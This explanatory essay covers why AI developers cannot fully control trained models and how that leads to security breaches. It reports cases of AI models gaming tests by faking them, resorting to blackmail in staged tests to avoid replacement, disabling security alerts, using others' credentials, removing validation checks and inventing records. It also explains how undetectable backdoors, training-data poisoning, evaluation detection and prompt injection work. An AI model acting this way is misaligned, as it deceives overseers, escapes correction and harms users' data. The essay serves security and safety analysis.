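# Why AI systems are hard for their creators to control, and how that bears on security breaches

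## What an AI product is, and what control and breach mean

A modern AI product, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or an email assistant, is built around a model, which is a very large network of numbers that a developer has trained on data. Conventional software follows rules that programmers wrote, but a model's behaviour comes from its training, and its developers cannot fully predict or direct it. Companies now let these products read private mail, delete files and send payments, so this lack of control affects security as well as quality. It is hard to say how far it leads to security breaches, partly because "control" and "breach" can each mean several things.

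### From training to a working product

A software vendor might sell offices an email assistant that sorts incoming mail, drafts replies and deletes messages its user no longer needs. The model inside it is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and a general-purpose model has billions or trillions of them. Whenever the model's output misses its target during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the next attempt comes slightly closer. The trained weights determine how the model responds to any text. If the assistant is polite to customers, that behaviour comes from a great many weights at once, rather than from a written instruction among them.

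The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this work. Developers first gather and clean an immense body of text, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train the model on this text, typically by having it predict the next word, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which can write a plausible continuation of an email, a contract or a joke but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a customer's complaint, it might write a reply or a second complaint.

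The model acquires the habit in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, here perhaps thousands of emails paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. People may supply the scores by rating replies, or a program may do it, for instance by checking whether code passes its tests. Either way, training optimizes for the score, which is a stand-in for what the developer wants.

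An AI product is a system built around one or more models. In ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. The vendor of the email assistant does similar work, often with a model that it rents from another company. The vendor also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before the user's text. These instructions cover whom the assistant works for, what tone to take, and the requirement that it propose deletions and wait for approval. The model receives them as more text in its input. Good post-training makes the model very likely to follow them, but nothing guarantees that it will.

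The vendor then adds tools for searching the mailbox and for sending and deleting messages. The model writes a request such as "delete message 41", and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The product is now an agent, a program in which a model chooses actions, carries them out with tools and acts on the results. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards institute, similarly describes such systems as at least one model plus "scaffolding" software that equips it with tools. The agent's permissions are the data it can read and the actions that the surrounding software lets it take. Unlike the system prompt, these permissions are enforced by ordinary code. If the mail server doesn't let the assistant's account delete messages,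 a request to delete one fails no matter what the model writes.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools, the harness that runs the agent's loop, and the environment that sets the outer limits on what the agent can do. The company says most security testing focuses on the model, although the harness and the environment do more to determine what happens when something goes wrong.

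### Predicting, directing and correcting

People who say that developers do not control their models may mean any of three things. The developer may be unable to predict what the model will do in a given situation. It may be unable to direct the model, which means producing the intended behaviour by training or instruction. Or it may be unable to correct a fault, which means removing it once somebody has found it and knowing that it is gone. A developer can have one of these abilities without another. For example, a vendor whose tests show the assistant misreading one request in fifty can forecast next month's errors quite well and still have no way to eliminate them.

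A harmless episode involved all three. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that later models used it even more. Nobody had predicted this. The company eventually traced the increase to reinforcement learning for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

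Direction also failed. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality. Correction was late and incomplete. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and testers soon noticed the goblins again. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to adding a prompt instruction that suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. Engineers did find the cause, which is evidence against the bleakest view of control, but it took them months, even though anyone could measure the fault by searching for a word.

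Developers concede that their models may not behave as intended. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, opens with this warning. It says people must be able to identify and correct a model's faults because training is "still far from perfect". Many mature safety-critical industries have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet offer comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

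The difficulty of correcting an AI system is clearest when it is compared with conventional software. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, makes this comparison. In a conventional program, an engineer can trace a fault to particular lines, rewrite them and confirm the repair by testing. An agent's faults are harder to reproduce, because the same input can yield different outputs, and even after retraining it is hard to confirm that a repair holds in every context. The comparison slightly overstates the reliability of conventional repairs, since nobody tests a large program exhaustively and old bugs do come back. But a programmer can change the faulty line and leave the rest alone, whereas retraining alters weights that serve many other purposes.

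The vendor of the email assistant has fewer ways to control the model than the model's developer does. If the vendor rents the model, it usually cannot change the weights itself and has to rely on the system prompt, the tools and the permissions.

### What counts as a breach

Security specialists sort breaches by what happens to the data. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) defines a breach of security as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality is lost when information reaches someone without authorisation, such as when the assistant forwards a contract to a stranger. Integrity is lost when someone or something modifies or destroys information without authorisation, such as when the assistant changes the account number on an invoice. Availability is lost when something disrupts access to information,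 such as when an office cannot open its mailbox.

European data protection law uses the same three forms but classifies the destruction of data differently. *Personal data breaches* (2025), a short guide from the European Data Protection Board, puts it under availability, so an emptied mailbox falls into a different category in the EU than in the US.

More importantly, the European definition covers accidents. In one of the guide's examples, an insurance agent received a spreadsheet with faulty settings and found that he could see details of about two dozen customers who were not his. He reported it at once, and the sender corrected it. Although nobody had attacked anything, it was still a breach, which the organisation had to record but did not have to report to the authorities.

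American definitions depend on the word "unauthorised", which can be hard to apply to the actions of AI agents. Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only that person's emails from that month. The agent deletes both sets. This fits badly with the usual US definition of a security incident, which requires an occurrence "without lawful authority", because the agent had valid permission to delete and nobody had compromised it. Anthropic concludes that existing frameworks have no category for such a case.

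The extra deletions may still count as a breach. Permission to use the delete function did not cover every message, and if authorisation means what the person responsible for the data agreed to, those deletions were unauthorised. A harder example from the same letter is an agent that works out salaries by combining documents, all of which it was allowed to read. NIST's request for comments, which Anthropic was answering, had already listed the behaviour of uncompromised models as a security risk, alongside attacks. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement among respondents that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

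A breach can therefore start with or without an attacker. With an attacker, a stranger sends the office an email containing text that the model treats as an instruction (a prompt injection), and the assistant forwards the contract. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a real case without an attacker. A user had told an assistant running on OpenClaw, a popular agent platform, only to suggest deletions. The assistant condensed its working text, as agents do when a task outgrows the amount a model can read at once, and the instruction was lost. It then deleted more than 200 emails. The hazard, meaning the feature of the surroundings that turned an ordinary action into a harmful one, was just a long inbox. A filter that scans incoming mail for hostile text would not have prevented the deletions, because there was no hostile text to find.

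### Expected loss

A simple product puts these pieces together:

expected loss = occasions for harm × chance the model acts badly on each × chance nothing outside the model stops it × loss per event

Here is an example with invented numbers. The email assistant reads 10,000 emails a month, and 1 in 1,000 is hostile, which gives 10 occasions for a breach. The model follows the hostile text in 2% of them, or 0.2 a month. Something outside the model, such as an approval step or a block on unknown recipients, stops half of those. That leaves 0.1 breaches a month, or about one every ten months. If the average breach costs $50,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a month. The actual number of breaches varies by chance. If each hostile email succeeds or fails independently, the office has roughly a 70% chance of at least one breach in a year. A vendor with 1,000 such customers should expect 100 breaches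 a month.

The same calculation applies when there is no attacker. Suppose, again with invented figures, that users give the assistant 400 clean-up jobs a month and that 1 in 100, or 4 jobs, involves an inbox long enough to push an instruction out of view. If the model deletes wrongly in 5% of those jobs and an approval step catches half of the errors, the result is again 0.1 breaches a month. Better filtering of hostile mail would lower the figure for breaches caused by attackers but would not change this one.

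The chance that nothing stops a bad action has to be the chance for the bad actions the model actually takes. If the outside check is also a model with similar weaknesses, an email that fools one will tend to fool the other, so "half" is too optimistic.

Lack of control over the model directly affects only one of the four factors, the chance that the model acts badly when an occasion arises. The loss per event depends much more on what the agent can reach. Anthropic gives the example of a model that falls for the same injection in two settings, a tightly closed environment with few tools and one with broad access to files and stored passwords. The damage is greater in the second. The loss also depends on what the mailbox contains. NIST's 2004 standard grades the possible harm from a breach as low, moderate or high, and rates a whole system by the most sensitive information in it, so a single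 file about a merger can set the rating for a mailbox that otherwise holds years of routine email.

It is less clear whether poor control also affects the other factors. If nobody predicted a fault, nobody built a check for it, so it would be more likely to go unstopped. Attackers may also send more hostile mail to a product they have learned to fool. However, a buyer who distrusts the model may grant it fewer permissions and so lose less when it fails. A fault in the weights also does not by itself expand what the mail server allows the assistant's account to do, unless the model finds a flaw in the software that enforces the limit.

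## Why trained behaviour cannot be fully specified or checked in advance

The case that developers lack control over their models does not rest on any single incident. It is a general argument about training, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers do not write a model's behaviour. An automated procedure adjusts the weights until the model scores well.
2. Several different behaviours can earn the same score, so a good score does not settle which of them the model has learned.
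3. Nobody can yet read the weights well enough to settle it by inspection.
4. Tests cover a small sample of the situations that a released product will meet.
5. A developer therefore cannot know in advance that the model will behave as intended in every situation, or know after a repair that the fault is gone.

*AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* argues this view forcefully. The 2026 memo is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. Its first example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and posting antisemitic remarks. Musk described changing the system prompt without success and complained that the problem was in the model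 itself. xAI later added an instruction that Grok should not look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. MIRI concludes that engineers can only patch such faults one at a time, by trial and error, with little insight into the cause.

The memo's premises hold up well, but they support a weaker claim than its title. They show that developers cannot give a guarantee. "Very limited ability" is a claim about degree, which needs rates to support it, and the memo gives almost none. Some of its cases come from ordinary use and others from staged tests, including one in which models resorted to blackmail when that was the only way to avoid being replaced. Engineers can also sometimes find the cause of a behaviour, as OpenAI did when it traced its goblins to a particular reward.

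### Several behaviours for one score

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a model to repair faulty programs, and gives it a point whenever a program passes its tests. The model can earn the point by repairing the program, but also by altering the tests or writing the expected answers directly into the program. Training strengthens whichever of these behaviours the model happens to produce. Researchers call this problem underspecification, because the reward does not determine which behaviour the model learns. Earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

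Which behaviour the model learns depends partly on how often it tries each one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on easy jobs it repairs the program in 60 attempts out of 100 and alters the tests in one. Nearly all the points then go to honest repair. If on hard jobs it repairs the program in 2 attempts out of 100 and alters the tests in 10, five-sixths of the points go to tampering, and the model learns to tamper when the work is hard. MIRI cites a case that fits this pattern. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet frequently cheated on hard coding problems by faking tests. One user found that the model apologised when caught, then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot.

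A developer can lock the test files so that a model earns no reward by altering them. Programs with the expected answers built in still pass, so the developer adds hidden tests. The developer can keep adding measures like these, but each one blocks only a shortcut that somebody has thought of.

A better score would not close the gap completely. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) separate two problems in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Outer alignment is the problem of finding a score that captures what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to pursue what that score rewards. Even if the score is perfect, a model may do what it rewards throughout training and behave differently afterwards. For example, a developer might reward the email assistant for asking before every deletion, but train it only on mailboxes with fewer than 500 messages.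 "Always ask" and "ask if the mailbox is small" would then receive identical scores. It would become clear which rule the model had learned when an office used it on a mailbox with 50,000 messages. OpenAI's goblins spread beyond Nerdy answers for a similar reason.

Instructions have gaps too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions a user who told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent applied this to a monitoring system's notifications and disabled security alerts. The instruction can be read that way, although a human colleague would probably have realised the user didn't mean it. No attacker was involved, but one could have taken advantage of the missing alerts.

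### Tracing a fault to weights

If the email assistant deletes a message without approval, its vendor will want to know why. In a conventional mail program, an engineer could find the faulty line and search the code for every other place that relies on it, and so judge the side effects of a correction fairly easily.

An engineer with access to the model's weights can also record every calculation the model performed, but the record is hard to interpret. Qwen3-32B, for example, uses almost all of its roughly 32 billion weights to produce each word. It uses them in the same way when the assistant does ask, as it should, so the engineer can't use the record to find a faulty weight to correct.

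Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a newsletter essay, disputes that it is unprecedented. People ran steam engines for a long time knowing only that they worked, and the effort to explain them produced thermodynamics. On that view, the lack of understanding is a stage that interpretability, the science of what the numbers inside a model do, may end.

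Interpretability researchers had long believed that a network with too few neurons (its small calculating units) packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make neurons nearly useless as a guide. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for this. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

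In *I Can See Everything*, a review of the essay and the excitement around it, thezvi points out that the two figures come from different models and different measures. He considers the essay an important advance, but one that does not put a solution to interpretability in sight. A vendor who knows that one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and another to requests for deletion still cannot tell whether the assistant will empty a particular inbox, because that depends on how a great many neurons interact while the model reads that inbox.

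Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The most useful new tools translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, into readable sentences. Anthropic published one such method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, in May 2026. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its deployed models, though they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate misbehaviour after the fact, often to find out what the model was "thinking" as it acted.

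Interpretability can help developers notice some faults and explain others, but it cannot certify a model before release. The need for it is also growing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor that text for signs of trouble, but some newer models make this harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

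### What a clean test run shows

A developer who cannot read the behaviour off the weights can still put the model through a large number of tests. There is a simple formula for how much reassurance this buys. Let *p* be the model's true failure rate per session. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them in a row pass is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

Statisticians usually look for the highest *p* at which a clean run would still have at least a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tests.

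After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000 sessions. In a product with a million sessions a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 300. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 10,000 would raise the bound to about 470 a day. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the fault, the earlier tests were, strictly speaking, run on a different set of weights.

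The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and the bound it gives is too low if they are not. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios repeated with different names and dates, and all versions of a scenario pass or fail together. The developer then has 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day.

The tests must also resemble real use. This is difficult partly because models often detect that they are being tested. OpenAI states that it cannot put a model into every possible environment and has to rely on proxies. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, by Dubach, summarises measurements of test detection made with Anthropic's translation method. The model internally detected an evaluation in 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and in 16% of a set of safety tests about destructive coding. The figure was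 under 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

OpenAI found that models especially prone to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that somebody is watching. The company suspects that the difference is partly due to what a model thinks the test is for. Models with better test scores did tend to do better in real use, so the tests were still a fair way to rank models. They are much less reliable for estimating how often a given model will fail, and the estimates can be too high or too low.

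OpenAI supplements its fixed tests by having a new model continue stored conversations, with identifying details removed, which gives a more realistic mix of tasks. It also runs auditor agents, which are models given a lot of computing power to keep changing a task in search of misbehaviour. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job, removing validation checks that blocked them, and making up replacement records without telling the user. This search finds failures that random sampling would almost never find. However, it can't measure how often models fail, because the auditors deliberately choose unusual situations, and it may miss failures in situations they didn't try. In 2026, several companies learned that their models had entered outside systems, which earlier testing had not led them to expect.

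### Formal limits

Several mathematical results appear to turn these practical difficulties into impossibilities. Each depends on assumptions that summaries tend to leave out.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study what a user can bring out of a model by choosing the text it reads. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad part has a share α of the mixture, which good training makes very small. Text that is more typical of the bad part shifts the balance towards it, in the way that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If each sentence shifts the logarithm of the odds by at least β on average, there is a prompt that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part, with a length in sentences of

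(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

where ε is how close to the bad part's behaviour the model has to come, on a scale from −1 to +1.

Because the formula is logarithmic, making the bad part much rarer adds little to the length of the prompt needed to bring it out. For a bad part with a share of one in 100 million, a β of 5 and an ε of 0.1, the formula gives 4.4 sentences. If further training makes the bad part a million times rarer, the length rises to only 7.2 sentences. A fault this rare would almost certainly never appear in 10,000 ordinary tests, but a handful of well-chosen sentences could still bring it out. Low failure rates in normal use are therefore poor evidence of what happens under attack.

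It is less certain how far this applies to a real product. Wolf and colleagues assume that the bad part stays bad whatever it reads, that it remains distinguishable from the good part, and that the weights do not change during use. In the abstract, the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem depends on these assumptions. Nobody knows how to extract such parts from an actual model, so the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to misbehave and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. The original model then lost its good behaviour after about as many sentences as the theory predicted, and a system prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed the change by about one sentence. They tested traits such as agreeableness, which are quite different from leaking a contract. The theorem also covers only what the model writes, not what its permissions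 allow it to do.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate classifier with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a rejection into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits of the application. Random spot checks will not reveal the backdoor, because applications that trigger it almost never occur by chance.

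Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of this. In the first, the supplier can put a backdoor into any classifier by building in a digital signature check, the mathematics software uses to confirm who issued a file. A buyer who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs cannot feasibly find even one case where the altered classifier differs from the original. In the second, stronger version, the buyer cannot detect the backdoor even by inspecting all the weights and the training data. This proof covers only two simple kinds of network, neither of which resembles a large language model, and it depends on certain problems in cryptography and statistics being as hard as experts believe.

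Both results concern deliberate sabotage by whoever does the training, so they provide little evidence about accidental faults. They matter to the email assistant's vendor because it rents its model from a supplier. If the supplier were dishonest, or somebody had broken into its training systems, inspecting the model might not reveal the sabotage.

Attackers who can only slip examples into the training data, which is called data poisoning, are in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a backdoor reaches the model solely through the labels on such examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. If training on a set of labelled examples can teach the model the rule, a defender with an equally large set can run the same training and learn it too. Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights were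 consistent with this result. However, the defender needs access to the weights and a good supply of inputs known to trigger the backdoor, and a company that suspects nothing won't have those inputs. Kaneko shows how to recover a backdoor's rule, but not how to detect that a backdoor exists.

The most sweeping claims rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. By this theorem, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Melo and colleagues sketch the reason. If a perfect verifier of good behaviour existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the answer is "safe" and behaves if the answer is "unsafe". The verifier would be wrong about that program, so no perfect verifier can exist.

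Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a developer needs a proof about only one. The theorem applies to ordinary software as well as AI, yet engineers have proved that particular compilers and operating-system kernels meet their specifications. Melo and colleagues point out that an AI system assembled from parts proven to have a property, by steps that preserve that property, will have it too. They also note that a model with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has a fixed size, a developer could in principle check every possible input.

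A check that is possible in principle may still take too many steps to carry out. An email of 1,000 characters, stored in the usual way, takes up 8,000 bits and so has 2^8000 possible versions, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 steps as a practical limit. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) responds to them. It accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, though the work may be hopelessly long. But it argues that a highly general AI would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system certified as safe will still be safe after its next change. That may matter a great deal for future systems. The email assistant's weights do not change between releases, so its vendor cannot check it mainly because the calculation is too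 large, and Rice's theorem adds little to the difficulty.

Melo and colleagues also propose a less demanding approach, which is to check each output as it appears and replace any that fails with a harmless default. This works only as well as the check does. A programmer can express "never send mail to an address outside the office" in a few lines, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognises whether a user still needs a message. Agents are harder to check because they call the model repeatedly, and a check that approves each step on its own may still let through a harmful sequence. A cap on the number of steps ensures that the agent stops, but the agent may still have done the wrong thing by then.

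### Reliable on average

Another reply to the general argument is that predicting each action is impossible but unnecessary. Suppose the assistant handles a million sessions a day and mishandles one in 10,000, with each error independent of the others. It would then make between about 80 and 120 errors on 95% of days. The vendor could not say which customers would be affected, but it could budget for the losses, buy insurance and decide whether the product was worth selling. Steam engines were similarly useful even though nobody could predict each failure. Some people who worry about AI also think well of current models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" and is seriously concerned only about later ones.

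This is a good reply for everyday errors, and premises 1 to 4 don't refute it. Most businesses already treat their employees' mistakes this way. But it holds only if future sessions resemble past ones. An update to the model or a new type of customer can change that, though careful monitoring would usually show the change within days.

The reply is much weaker against attackers, because a steam engine has no opponent studying it for weak points. The one-in-10,000 rate is an average over the emails that people ordinarily send, but an attacker who finds a message that works half the time will send that message. The errors are also no longer independent, because every customer's email assistant uses the same weights. A message that works in one office will probably work in a thousand others at the same time, whereas a trick that deceives one clerk may fail on the next, who has different habits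 and may have heard of it.

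## Why a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

The software around the email assistant keeps track of who wrote what, but the language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one long text. Only its training makes it act on some sentences and merely report others, so attackers can search for a message that it will act on.

### One sequence of tokens

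Suppose a user asks the assistant for a one-sentence summary of an email from a caterer. The email confirms lunch for 40 people on Thursday at $12 a head and ends, "Please start any summary of this message with the allergy deadline, which is Tuesday." The caterer wants the office to notice the deadline and isn't attempting an attack.

The software joins the vendor's system prompt, the user's request and the caterer's email into one text, with a marker before each to label its source. It then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "summary" gets the same embedding whether the vendor, the user or the caterer wrote it.

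The model processes these numbers in many layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the update into two sums:

new value = sum of (share × content) over trusted text + sum of (share × content) over untrusted text

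The model computes new shares for every text. It can't give the whole email a share of zero, because then it couldn't summarise the email. The caterer's closing sentence therefore goes into the same total as the user's request.

The model uses the numbers at the last position to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose "Lunch" has an 80% chance of being the first word of the summary and "Allergy" has a 15% chance. If the software picks "Allergy", the assistant has followed the caterer's instruction. The assistant writes tool requests in the same way, so a sentence in an email can also change the probability that it writes "delete message 41".

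The source markers began as a formatting trick. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that an early model given the question "What is 1+1?" might continue with another question. Users got answers by laying out the text like a play script, with a label for each speaker. Developers later replaced the typed labels with special markers that the software inserts and users do not control. The markers are therefore genuine, but they are still only one more input to the model's prediction.

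Models can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) built a simulated email client around Phi-3-medium and told the model never to act on requests in emails. When they asked it to summarise a friendly note about a team event, it also sent the reply the note requested.

To measure the problem, they put a stray question, such as what a group of crows is called, either among the instructions or in the data. A model's separation score is the share of questions it leaves unanswered in the data, counting only those it answers among the instructions. If a model answers 90 questions among the instructions and still answers 60 of them in the data, it scores 33%. None of the models they tested scored high. Better prompts and extra training either helped little or made the models less useful.

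### What a database does differently

The same confusion caused decades of trouble in databases. A website might take whatever a visitor types as a name and paste it into a command in SQL, the language many databases use. If the visitor's text contains punctuation that ends the name early, the database treats the rest as a command. This attack, called SQL injection, can let an outsider copy or alter an entire database.

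Parameterised queries prevent it. The program first gives the database a command with a blank in it, in effect "find the customer whose name is ___", which fixes the command's structure. The visitor's text then fills the blank, and the database can only compare it with the names on file. If the text looks like an order to delete every customer, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody.

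Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection and compared it to SQL injection. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that text supplied for translation could make GPT-3, an OpenAI model, abandon the translation. Willison hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data separately. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with two separate inputs, but it was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison considered a true equivalent of SQL's parameterised query "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to build on existing designs.

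SQL has a formal grammar, so a database can separate commands from values without interpreting what either is about. English has no grammar that reliably separates instructions from information. "The deadline is Tuesday" can be a fact, a reminder or an order, depending on who says it to whom. Users also sometimes want an assistant to follow instructions in data, whereas a website never needs its database to run a customer's name as a command. If a user writes "do whatever Maria asks in her email", Maria's email becomes a set of instructions.

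Willison (2022) published *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* within days of naming the problem. He said he knew of no reliable defence, and that a defence which worked 99% of the time would only delay a successful attack. He also said that anyone who could write a sentence in a human language was a potential attacker.

At first, people mostly pictured a user typing the hostile text. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider could leave it where an application would find it, such as on a web page. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat. The victim only has to ask an ordinary question that leads the model to read the page. With the email assistant, the attack is even simpler, because anyone who knows the address can send the model text.

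### The confused deputy

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned engineers against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison leads them to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles instructions and data differently. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prefer instructions, or highlighting which text is data, are attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have.

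David C, a technical director at the agency, proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program whose user can get it to misuse powers that the user lacks. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive debugging notes. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

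The compiler was allowed to change that file even though the customer was not. The compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to keep the two separate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of pass that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with the company's pass and the debugging notes with one the customer supplied. A customer without a pass for the billing file could no longer get the compiler to overwrite it.

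The email assistant is in the compiler's position because it can delete mail on the user's behalf while it reads text from strangers. A programmer could specify, in each line of Hardy's compiler that opened a file, whose authority to use. But a model's request to delete message 41 comes from a calculation that mixes the user's words with the stranger's, and nothing in the request records whose words prompted it.

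For this reason David C thinks the flaw may never be fully mitigated. He advises organisations to make attacks less likely and less harmful, chiefly by limiting what the model can do. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he advises them to consider whether a language model suits the job. He also fears that the flaw will follow the same course as SQL injection. Security specialists knew about SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases that few of them had protected.

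His diagnosis is right about the design of these models but a little too strong as a description of what they learn, because training makes them treat text from different sources differently.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a model to prioritize instructions by their source. The paper compares earlier models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. Operating systems solved that problem by ranking programs. OpenAI's researchers similarly ranked texts, with the system prompt first, then the user's messages, then web pages and other tool results.

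The researchers could not simply train the model to ignore all lower-ranked instructions, because it should follow some of them. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should reply in Spanish if a user asks it to. So they made one set of training examples in which the instructions agreed. They split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" across different ranks and trained the model to write the poem anyway. In another set the instructions conflicted, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction on a web page as a conflict, so the assistant would ignore the caterer's request about the allergy deadline, however sensible it was.

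The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo much harder to trick into revealing its system prompt. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks, although the training data contained none. However, the model refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger examined GPT-4o mini, a later OpenAI model with this kind of training, and concluded that system instructions "are still not a security boundary", as Willison reported in *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*.

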